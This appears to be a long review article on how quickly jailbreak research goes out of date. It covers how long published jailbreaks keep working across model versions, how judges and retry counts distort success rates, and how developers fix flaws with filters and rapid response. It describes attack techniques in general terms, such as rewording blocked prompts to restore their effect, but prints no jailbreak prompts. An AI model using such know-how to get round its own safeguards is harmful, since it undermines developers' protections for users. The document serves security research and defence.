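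Skipping peer review explains only part of why preprints study newer models than journal papers do. Gabashvili compared the age of models in preprints on the day of posting with the age of those in journal manuscripts on the day of receipt, before review had started. After adjusting for the year and the source of the record, the preprints' models were still 109 days younger on average. The difference disappeared in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for which model each paper tested, as one would expect if people who post preprints differ mainly in choosing newer models.

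A recent preprint can still report tests of old models. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, in which the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that randomised trials lag behind current AI systems more because of which models researchers choose than because trials take a long time to plan and run. In their data, 62 percent of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

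This second comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because it included only 22 trials. Its main measure also seems to date each study by the latest release in the model family the study names, since a more pessimistic check used the earliest release instead. A trial of "GPT-4" could therefore look current even if the researchers had used a version more than a year old. Half of the trials that named a model family did not identify the version, so readers often cannot check which one was used.

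Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so they can replace the model partway through. Replacing the model suits a trial of how doctors work with an AI assistant better than a trial of one model's accuracy, where it would change what the researchers are measuring.

### What is known about security papers

The closest thing to a measurement of model age in security research is a review by Evertz and colleagues of 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences. They did not calculate how old the models were, and most of the papers did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to do so exactly. None of those papers discussed the omission.

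Even the exact name of an open-weight model may not be enough to identify the system tested. People often run compressed copies to save memory, and compression can change how well the safeguards work. Evertz and colleagues tested several copies of CodeLlama 7B, a small programming model, from one distributor. The attack success rate ranged from 14.29 to 69.52 percent, depending on the amount of compression.

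*Diagnose Before You Refine*, a jailbreak attack paper from October 2026, tested eight models. Three were hosted models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5, and the other five were small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The paper is up to date by the usual measure, which counts only the newest model tested, but most of its targets were about two years old or older.

*Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash because they were prominent and affordable. The paper appeared in November 2025, three months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Two papers cannot show what is typical, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, also criticizes many benchmarks for covering only a few models. It notes that an attack may fail on a newer version from the same family, making the benchmark's results outdated.

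The evidence on where AI security papers appear is better. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) went through the bibliographies of 16 surveys published at leading security venues and classified 1,162 of the cited papers as work on attacks or on defences.

| Where the cited paper appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Share of all 1,162 |
|---|---|---|---|
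| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 54% |
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 24% |
| Preprint servers and other outlets | 123 | 131 | 22% |

Security venues published about two attack papers for every defence paper, while AI venues published roughly equal numbers of each. Zhang did not record which models the papers tested or how long review took. The collection also goes back to 2010 and includes a lot of work on image recognition, so it is not a sample of jailbreak research.

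According to Zhang, the imbalance exists because an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks on many models. The evidence in an attack paper may therefore come from a single version that users can no longer access by the time the paper appears.

Bibliographies add a further delay. In Zhang's data, the number of cited papers falls after 2022, almost certainly because surveys take time to write and publish, not because research slowed. The same delay affects threat taxonomies that draw on this literature.

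Much of the research on language model attacks circulates as preprints. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) analysed 932 preprints posted on arXiv between January 2023 and June 2026, taken from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities that covers 803 models. The collection contained only preprints, so it cannot show what share later passed peer review.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 papers in a neighbouring area, AI agents that do security work, and found them in 73 venues. The five security venues with more than one of these papers together published only 16 of the 100.

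There seem to be no figures on review time for AI papers at security conferences. The 77 conference papers in Gabashvili's collection had a median model age of 509 days, about the same as journal articles. However, they were not security papers, and some were dated by the conference, which can be later than the first online copy. For jailbreak preprints, the model age is probably closer to Gabashvili's preprint figure of about seven months than to the overall figure of almost sixteen months, but this is a guess.

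### An old model does not make a result false

None of these studies shows that the papers were wrong. Gabashvili notes that a model's successor may not perform better on the task in question, and that the older model may not have been retired. Gringras and Salahshoor make a similar point about how far a tested model is from the best one.

They also tested the common suspicion that papers with discouraging conclusions about AI tend to use weak models, and found no sign of it. If anything, papers with negative conclusions used models slightly closer to the best available, by 0.29 points, and the difference was well within the range of chance. This doesn't show that any particular negative result would hold up on a newer model.

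In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* described an Oxford University study in which AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time the article appeared, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

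The study's error rate may no longer be accurate because the models it tested are old. Its finding about users is less likely to be outdated, since a new model does not make people better at describing their symptoms. But a newer model might ask better follow-up questions, so this finding could be outdated too.

In security, a model's age can matter less than whether people still run it. An attack on a 2024 open-weight model is still a problem for a company that built its help desk on that model. A test that found no vulnerability in a model last month is weak evidence about the replacement released this week. A model's age also doesn't indicate how long a jailbreak keeps working.

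### Claim currency and dated wording

Iacono proposes judging how current each claim is instead of giving the whole paper an expiry date. The ranking below is Iacono's, and the security examples are illustrations.

| Type of claim | Example from security | How sensitive it is to change |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Model A resists jailbreaks better than model B | High after a major new release or a change in the test setup |
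| Behaviour of a deployed system | The chatbot refuses a certain kind of request | High when the product, its policy or the way users reach it changes |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Models confuse instructions with data | Varies, as the pattern may last even when the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Staff trust the assistant's summaries too readily | Often lower, but still partly dependent on the model |

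A jailbreak paper usually contains several of these types of claim. Its attack success rate belongs in one of the top two rows and needs checking after almost any update, while its explanation of why the attack worked may hold for years. A reader who discards the whole paper because the model is no longer available could lose an explanation that still holds. The ranking is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would sort the same claims in the same way.

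Dated wording takes the least effort of Iacono's recommendations. For the invented library assistant, the finding would read "Tansy 2, tested on the library's website on 3 March 2025, gave away the ending in 80 of 100 attempts". Iacono also suggests adding a short note when a journal accepts the paper, listing the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. This helps readers even if the researchers cannot repeat any of the tests.

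Gabashvili goes further and suggests that researchers release dated results, code and model outputs before peer review ends, where they are allowed to. An embargo may delay this for a vulnerability finding. Gabashvili also wants papers to give the date of the last test, so that readers can tell a deliberate study of an old model from a study published a year after it was finished.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

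Gringras and Salahshoor turned similar advice into a checklist of 13 items called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, how the researchers accessed it, when they tested it, and settings such as tools, prompts and the number of runs. It also covers whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The checklist's current version, 1.2, is a draft open for public comment.

They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items, known as the Core 3:

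- the exact model version
- the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, such as the best that AI can do or what a cheaper model can do
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

Most papers could meet this requirement in about two sentences, but the rule is not settled. The separate specification and the journal template would require rejecting papers that lack the model version or the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules.

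For vulnerability findings, the version and date are the better choice. A developer needs the test date to match a report to a particular state of a hosted system, but few of the papers in the audit gave one. For security, the checklist would also need to cover safeguards, which none of its 13 titles mentions. Two tests of the same model on the same day can give different results if one goes through a product with an extra filter.

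### Reruns on successor models

Reporting the date and version tells readers what the researchers tested, but only a new test can show whether the result still holds. Repeating a whole study after every release would be expensive and often pointless. Iacono therefore recommends a small "sentinel" set of cases for claims that are important and likely to change. Researchers would choose the cases in advance, favouring borderline examples, difficult items and serious failures, and run them on the successor model. They would publish the outcome as a dated supplement, including any result that reverses the original conclusion, and leave the original analysis unchanged.

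Few researchers do anything like this. Only three of Iacono's 40 papers clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a successor model, and one more added a late check on a newer model. It is also unknown whether a small set of tests reliably predicts the result of a full rerun.

Jailbreaks need extra care because a developer may have blocked the published inputs without removing the weakness. If the sentinel set contains only those inputs, a success on the new model shows that the problem remains, but a failure doesn't show that it has been fixed. The set should therefore also include new wordings of the same technique, and the researchers should report success rates for the old and new inputs separately.

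## How long does a jailbreak keep working?

A jailbreak copied word for word from the internet often stops working within months, usually when the developer moves to a new version of the model. The technique behind it tends to last longer, because an attacker can adapt it to the new version. No one seems to have published a half-life for jailbreaks, so the best evidence comes from studies that ran the same attacks on several models. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the studies disagree about how much harder newer models are to attack.

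### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now* that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine members. People shared these small families for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger ones. The longest-lived family circulated for 280 days, from 8 February to 15 November 2023. One of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days.

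These figures show how long people shared the prompts, not how long the prompts worked. A prompt can stay on a website for years after it stops working, and people can use it long before it becomes public. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public sites.

Shen and colleagues therefore also tested 55 prompts, five from each of the larger families, on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They combined each prompt with each of 390 questions that OpenAI's policy forbade the model to answer, and submitted each combination five times.

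| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions asked without a jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts had a success rate below 10 percent, and asking the question plainly worked better than using a typical jailbreak. That version refused to do a simple sum when the request came inside one of the failed prompts. OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that detected the prompts themselves, whatever question came with them.

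Lesser-known prompts did slightly better. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, whose average success rate fell from 64.4 percent in March to 16.2 percent in November. Three of these prompts still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

Light rewording undid part of the fix. It raised the average success rate of the 55 prompts on the November version from 10.3 percent to as much as 38.8 percent, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7 to 85.7 percent. Fewer than ten tries were usually enough to beat the original prompt's rate. OpenAI had blocked many of the inputs, but the techniques still worked some of the time.

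These results suggest a half-life of roughly 140 days. The estimate assumes that all 55 prompts worked in March and that a prompt stops working once its success rate drops below 10 percent. By that measure, 16 still worked on the November version, 250 days later. Nearly all of the actual decline came with one new version rather than gradually.

### Reruns on successive models

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded one of these sudden drops while testing 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from 19 January to 30 August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the name "GPT-3.5" to a newer version of the model, and 11 of the 12 attacks became less successful. Success rates fell most for fixed prompts written by people and less for attacks that adjust their prompts to the model's answers. After that, success rates on GPT-3.5 fluctuated only a little.

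GPT-4 stayed on the same version for the whole period, and the attacks on it worked about as well in August as in January. If the developer doesn't change the system, a seven-month-old jailbreak can work as well as a new one.

How long a single prompt keeps working also depends on the developer. Chu and colleagues tested a fixed prompt from a family that was already circulating in March 2023. In their main comparison of nine models, it succeeded on 99 percent of questions on GPT-3.5, 62 percent on GPT-4 and none on Llama 3. It also succeeded on every question on DeepSeek-V3, released more than 21 months after the family appeared. A company that switched from Llama 3 to the newer DeepSeek model would have become vulnerable to a prompt that had failed on its old model.

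*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen did not steadily become more resistant to three automated attacks. The attacks wrote new prompts for each model, so the study tested whether the techniques still worked, not whether old prompts did. The newest GPT-4o version resisted best, and the smallest Qwen models improved with each generation. But the smallest Llama 3 model was the weakest of its line against two of the three attacks, and the newest mid-sized Qwen model was easier to attack than earlier ones. The paper came out in March 2026, when the newest OpenAI model it tested was almost 16 months old.

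Together, these studies give an unusually full history of GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks worked well on the March and June 2023 versions and mostly failed on the November one. In tests by Chu and colleagues, the January 2024 version, which OpenAI switched to in February, resisted jailbreaks better than the June version. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it resisted them less well than the November version. Evertz and colleagues also found a later version of GPT-3.5 to be more vulnerable than an earlier one. A tester who saw the attacks fail on the November version and concluded that they no longer worked could have been wrong about the next release.

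Resistance may have slipped because OpenAI loosened safeguards that made the model less useful, though the company has not explained the change. The November version was the best of the three at resisting jailbreaks and the worst at simple classification. It scored 18.9 percent on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, while the other two versions scored 87.4 and 74.2 percent. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples, it refused more jailbreaks but did worse on three classification tasks.

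*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of improvement. It tested 11 attacks on 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series. Overall, the attacks succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was particularly clear within a single model family.

The difference from Liu and colleagues' results probably comes largely from how each team wrote its prompts. Huang and colleagues prepared 660 prompts with the help of Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini and tried them on all 12 models, while Liu and colleagues fitted their prompts to each target. Newer models may therefore have become better at resisting old prompts without becoming much better at resisting new prompts that use the same technique. The two teams also used different attacks, questions and judges, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

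Huang and colleagues noticed that some small models resisted an attack only because they could not follow its complicated instructions, and gave confused answers instead of harmful ones. A more capable successor may follow the instructions correctly. The attack that failed in the original test would then work, and the finding that the model was safe would be out of date.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns published attacks into code that anyone can rerun. They reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them using only the papers that described them because no official code existed. Under the original papers' conditions, the reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Larger errors could cancel out in that average, but it suggests most of the attacks were reproduced faithfully.

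The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on 10 models with the same questions and judge. On GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5 percent, but individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent. The failures included the 2023 prompt that had worked so well on DeepSeek-V3. Three other attacks succeeded at least 78 percent of the time.

These tests show that a newer model can be much more resistant to one group of attacks and no more resistant to another. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers succeeded 71.5 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 26.8 percent on GPT-5.1. For attacks that make several independent attempts, the success rate rose from 45 to 50.9 percent. The adaptive attacks that had outlasted fixed prompts in 2024 were therefore not the most successful group on GPT-5.1. Because this was a single round of tests, it cannot show when any attack stopped working.

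### Old jailbreaks on the models of 2026

The most recent counts come from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws and sells a tool for testing models. It runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model at release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last count is incomplete because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control order, before 0DIN had finished its test. Hall called 11 a minimum and expected the number to rise once access returned.

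These counts cannot be converted into success rates because Hall did not give the size of the catalogue. It is also unclear whether 0DIN added jailbreaks between the tests. If the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 were all among the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, then 70 percent kept working after the change of model. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives 8 percent, but this is less reliable. Fable 5 could also pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so some of the drop may be due to the product around the model.

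0DIN has a commercial reason to stress that old jailbreaks still work on new models. It has less reason to exaggerate how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, so the downward trend is the more believable part of its account.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) is one of the few jailbreak papers that include a rerun on a later model. It ran its main tests in May 2026, reported the attack to the developers, and then tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. The attack was much less effective than on the original models, but it still worked some of the time. The older attacks used for comparison either failed or did not get past the checks in front of the model. The rerun cannot show how much of the decline came from the report and how much from changes OpenAI would have made anyway.

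### The time experts need to find a new jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several leading developers, measures how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, rather than how long the jailbreak keeps working. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours. The institute had still broken the safeguards of every model it had tested.

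Expert time measures how hard it is to find a working jailbreak, while survival measures how long that jailbreak keeps working. The two can vary independently. One developer's model might take seven hours to jailbreak but then stay unfixed for a year, while another's might take 10 minutes but have each jailbreak blocked the same day.

The experts who jailbroke the first model in 10 minutes used a public attack they already knew. Their result shows that an old jailbreak still worked on that model, but it is weak evidence of how long they would have needed to invent a new one. The roughly 40-fold increase in time therefore partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and searching for one.

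Davies called expert time a rough measure, and even at one point in time it varies by type of request and by developer. On one model, the experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the newest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies credited the improvement to targeted spending on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

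A simple calculation shows why a defender needs to know both numbers. Suppose an attacker needs s hours to find a jailbreak, each jailbreak lasts L hours, and the attacker starts a new search as soon as the old one fails. The share of time without a working jailbreak is

s / (s + L)

If the search takes seven hours and each jailbreak lasts 30 days, the attacker is locked out about 1 percent of the time. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after a day, the share rises to 23 percent. If the search takes 10 minutes and each jailbreak still lasts a day, it is less than 1 percent. These lifetimes are invented, and the calculation assumes the attacker searches without breaks, but it shows that a long search protects a model much better when old jailbreaks also stop working quickly.

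### How measurement can create or hide obsolescence

A rerun shows that an attack has weakened only if both tests count success in the same way. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. They scored the answers in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts an answer as a success unless it contains a standard phrase of refusal.
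- A trained classifier gives the answer a risk score.
- A language model checks whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.

One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96 percent) when judged by keyword matching, 94 (62.7 percent) when judged by the classifier, and four (2.7 percent) when judged by the language model. The researchers examined 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely repeated the request. Such answers contain no refusal but give an attacker nothing useful.

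If a 2024 paper scored an attack by keyword matching and a 2026 rerun scored it with the language model, the attack would seem to have almost stopped working, even if nothing else had changed. Using keyword matching in both years could hide a real decline, because the attack would still score highly against a model that had stopped giving useful answers but didn't apologise.

The true rate may differ from 2.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their language-model judge against human labels, and it was not always the strictest of the three judges. For another attack, the language model counted 56 successes in 150 cases where the classifier counted none.

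Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers to jailbreak prompts, leaving out the obvious refusals, and had people label them. The labelers judged that 73 of the answers, or 22 percent, really answered the harmful question. The team then tested several automatic judges from earlier papers alongside a new one of their own. Their own was right 97 percent of the time, and the worst 29 percent.

The published scores imply that one of the older judges marked all 330 answers as failures. It was still right 78 percent of the time, because 78 percent of the answers were failures. The judge from *JailbreakRadar* marked about 305 as successes. The same answers could therefore have produced a success rate of 0, 22 or 92 percent, depending on the judge.

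Chu and colleagues had reported that their judge agreed with people on 94.84 percent of 640 answers. Huang and colleagues used harder examples, required a complete answer and ran the judge on a smaller model, so the judge's poor result in their test is partly due to the new conditions. The success rates in *JailbreakRadar* may still be too high. Its finding that most attacks weakened in February 2024 is more reliable, because Chu and colleagues used the same judging method throughout.

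The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. By the same calculation, a prompt just below the 10 percent threshold used above for GPT-3.5 could have nearly a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten attempts. A researcher who allows only one attempt may conclude that the attack no longer works, even though it would still be useful to someone willing to keep trying.

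Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. The language-model judge rated at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests.

A quick retest can mislead for the same reason. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten answers to each jailbreak prompt from a model and scored every answer. Most prompts got the same score each time, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Someone who tried one of those prompts only once could easily have concluded that it no longer worked.

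Researchers need many failed attempts to show that an attack now rarely works. If n independent attempts all fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Thirty failures rule out a success rate much above 10 percent, and about 300 are needed to rule out one much above 1 percent. For the cleanest comparison, researchers would run the old and new models side by side with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts. If the old model is no longer available, they can at least rescore its saved answers with the new judge.

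### A worked example with assumed half-lives

The median publication in the previous section tested a model about 15.6 months old. The half-life formula gives the share of attacks that would still work after that time. The half-lives in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much that share depends on them.

| Assumed half-life | After 3 months, about one 90-day disclosure window | After 7.2 months, the median model age in preprints | After 15.6 months, the overall median |
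|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 44% | 16% |
| 12 months | 84% | 66% | 41% |
| 60 months | 97% | 92% | 84% |

After the median paper's delay of 15.6 months, a reader should expect about one in six of its attacks to still work if the half-life is six months (2^(−15.6/6) ≈ 0.16), and about five in six if it is 60 months (2^(−15.6/60) ≈ 0.84). The age of a paper's models is therefore not enough to tell whether its attacks are out of date.

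The example assumes that researchers found each attack on the day the model came out. If they found the attacks six months later, only 9.6 months would pass before publication, and 33 percent of attacks with a six-month half-life would still work. The 15.6-month median also comes mostly from papers outside security.

Six months is a plausible half-life for fixed prompts on a commercial model that its developer keeps updating, given the rough estimate of 140 days for GPT-3.5. The 60-month figure has much less support, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and nobody has yet tracked jailbreaks of it for 60 months.

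### The input, the technique or the weakness

The exact input is usually the first part of a finding to go out of date. One new version of GPT-3.5 stopped most of the well-known prompts of 2023 from working, and another weakened nearly every attack in the 2024 tests. But an input can keep working for as long as the system stays the same. One version of GPT-4 remained about as easy to attack for seven months because OpenAI left it in place.

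Techniques generally last longer, though often with a lower success rate. Rewording made some of the blocked GPT-3.5 prompts work again, and the attack from May 2026 still worked sometimes on GPT-5.6 Sol. A technique can also fail on one version and work again on the next. Other techniques seem to stop working permanently, at least on some models, as several of the attacks that scored zero on GPT-5.1 suggest.

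The underlying weakness has lasted the longest. Safeguards on language models still fail against a determined attacker, and the UK institute's experts had found no exception in two years of testing. In a June 2026 statement that Hall quoted, Anthropic said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". A general warning that a model can be jailbroken is therefore likely to stay true for some time, but it is too vague to help a developer decide what to fix or help a user judge whether an attack from last year still works on a current model.

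## How quickly do AI developers fix reported flaws?

A developer can build a filter against a newly reported jailbreak in under an hour and test it the same day, but the filter may take much longer to reach users. The few fixes with public dates took from five days to more than three months, and in other cases nobody outside the company knows whether a fix exists. Most fixes block a specific input or technique but leave the underlying weakness in place.

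### What a fix can be

The quickest fix is usually to add or retrain a classifier, without changing the model itself. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens what users type, what the model answers, or both. It scores each exchange for how harmful it looks and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an existing classifier can often be adjusted in 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposes a basic fault in the defences may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The repair times for filters in this table are Anthropic's, and the others are rough estimates.

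| Fix | Speed | What it usually stops | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | 1 to 10 days | A technique and many of its variants | Some refusals of harmless requests |
| New type of filter | Weeks to months | Several techniques | Can be lower than before if the design is better |
| Further training of the model | Usually arrives with a new version | Several techniques, each only partly | More refusals and sometimes worse results on other tasks |
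| Changed product permission | Similar to a software update | One kind of damage, whatever input the attacker uses | A feature becomes slower or disappears |
| Account ban | As soon as monitoring finds the user | One attacker | None, unless the ban is a mistake |
| Replacement model | Months, or hours if another model is ready | Attacks that worked only on the old model | Users lose the model they chose |

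Fixing a flaw through further training is slow because the developer has to check everything else the new version does. The training can also make the model worse at other tasks. After safety training, a small Qwen model refused more jailbreaks but got worse at classification.

Restricting a model's permissions limits what an attacker gains from fooling it. For example, the library that runs Tansy could require a librarian to approve every cancelled fee. A borrower might still persuade Tansy that a loan never happened, but Tansy could not cancel the fee on its own.

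A developer can ban an account only if it notices the attack, and the ban doesn't stop anyone else from using the same jailbreak. Anthropic keeps data from customers of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy harms its relations with customers.

Filters now need less computing power and block fewer requests. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers blocked 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that would have blocked 0.05 percent, based on a trial in which it judged real traffic without affecting what users saw. The newer system screens all traffic with a check that needs very little computing power and passes only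 suspicious exchanges to a more careful one.

This redesign was the slower kind of repair. Testers had found attacks that the older system missed because it judged the model's answers without looking at the questions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads both together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the first version of the new one. At the old rate, about four would have been expected, so two could easily be luck. A second version that needs less computation had five in 569,000 attempts, where the old rate would give about 11. Luck is a less likely explanation for that result, although the test questions and the rewards for testers had changed in between.

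No tester found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final system. Testers in the paid programme found none for the second version either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort. When a testing programme finds no jailbreak, that is therefore better evidence that one is hard to find than that none exists.

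### How fixing a model differs from patching software

The developer of a hosted model fixes a flaw by changing its own servers, so everyone who uses the model there gets the fix at once. This removes most of the patch gap found in ordinary software, where each user has to install the patch and the version number shows whether they have. Other companies that sell access to the model may get the fix later. For example, Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

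The developer can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard, hidden from users, that restricted help with building advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. It then changed the cybersecurity filter before the July relaunch and the biology filter in August.

Someone who tested "Claude Fable 5" on 10 June, 2 July and 8 August would have encountered at least two changes to its safeguards after the first test, although the model's name stayed the same. The model that answered blocked requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

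A fix to a model may also work only some of the time. A good software patch blocks every input that exploited the flaw, whereas a filter classifies each request separately and is sometimes wrong. A database patch that let through one attack in 200 would be considered a failure, but that rate is good for a jailbreak filter, especially if each failed attempt makes the developer more likely to notice the attacker.

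Few of these fixes work on an open-weight model. Filters on the developer's servers, account bans and product permissions depend on people using the model through the developer. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the old one from other people's computers, so a jailbreak discovered years after release will still work on every unmodified old copy.

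Much depends on who holds the model. Anthropic's safety planning counts theft of its model weights, the parameters that make up the model, as a way for an attacker to get a private copy without these safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model gives everyone such a copy when it releases the model. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can add filters, but one host's fix doesn't protect another host's customers.

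Flaws in the product around a model behave more like software bugs. For example, the image check that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023 is ordinary code. Engineers can test it against a list of cases, and it gives the same result each time, however the attacker words the hidden instruction. But the model still follows hidden instructions, so an attacker who finds another way to send data out can steal it again. Customers who run the product on their own machines also face a patch gap until they install the update.

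### Blocking a whole class of attacks from a few examples

The idea behind today's fast filters comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They asked how quickly a developer could recover from a new jailbreak, instead of trying to build a defence that would stop every future one, because other researchers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of their release.

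"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" compares five defences against six known jailbreak techniques. The researchers gave each defence a few successful examples of each technique, sometimes only one. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per technique, each aimed at a different harmful request, a step the paper calls jailbreak proliferation. The most effective defence was a filter trained on these imitations together with harmless messages. The researchers placed it in front of GPT-4o, a small Llama 3 model and a small Mistral model.

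Given one example of each technique, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on new attacks of the same kind. It cut the rate by 93.6 percent on unseen, altered versions, so about one in 16 of the attacks that used to succeed still did. Much of the reduction came from training the filter on imitations of the original examples. Across both kinds of test, the average success rate was 12 percent without the imitations and about 1.3 percent with the full set.

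A defence that searched for fixed text patterns did well on attacks of the same kind but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. Similarly, in 2023, some jailbreak prompts that OpenAI had blocked worked again after they were reworded.

The filter had little effect on harmless requests in the experiment, but it may affect them more in practice. Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on harmless messages from the same collection, so it may have learned what that collection looks like. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, which is a large assumption for a technique that nobody has reported. The approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges over weeks, but a fix the next day comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

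By May 2025, Anthropic had tried the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack its classifiers. It split the prompts in half by date, trained a filter on imitations of the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days.

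The drawback showed up on a set of advanced biology questions, where the share of wrongly blocked requests rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought that adding harmless biology examples to the training data would lower that share.

This test is more realistic than the 2024 experiment, but it still favours the defender, because people wrote the later prompts before the new filter existed and so weren't trying to get round it. The result shows that a filter can catch later prompts similar to those it has already seen, but not how long it will keep working once attackers try to get round it.

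Anthropic nevertheless used this evidence for a forecast. It expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less. If only one such jailbreak is available at a time, the share of days with a working one is

f = F / T

where F is the number of days from publication to fix and T is the average number of days between one publication and the next. With a five-day fix, the forecast holds if a new jailbreak appears no more than once every 25 to 50 days. If one appeared every week, Anthropic would have to fix each within roughly 17 to 34 hours. The company has not published figures that would show whether the forecast came true.

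Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who quote Google in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

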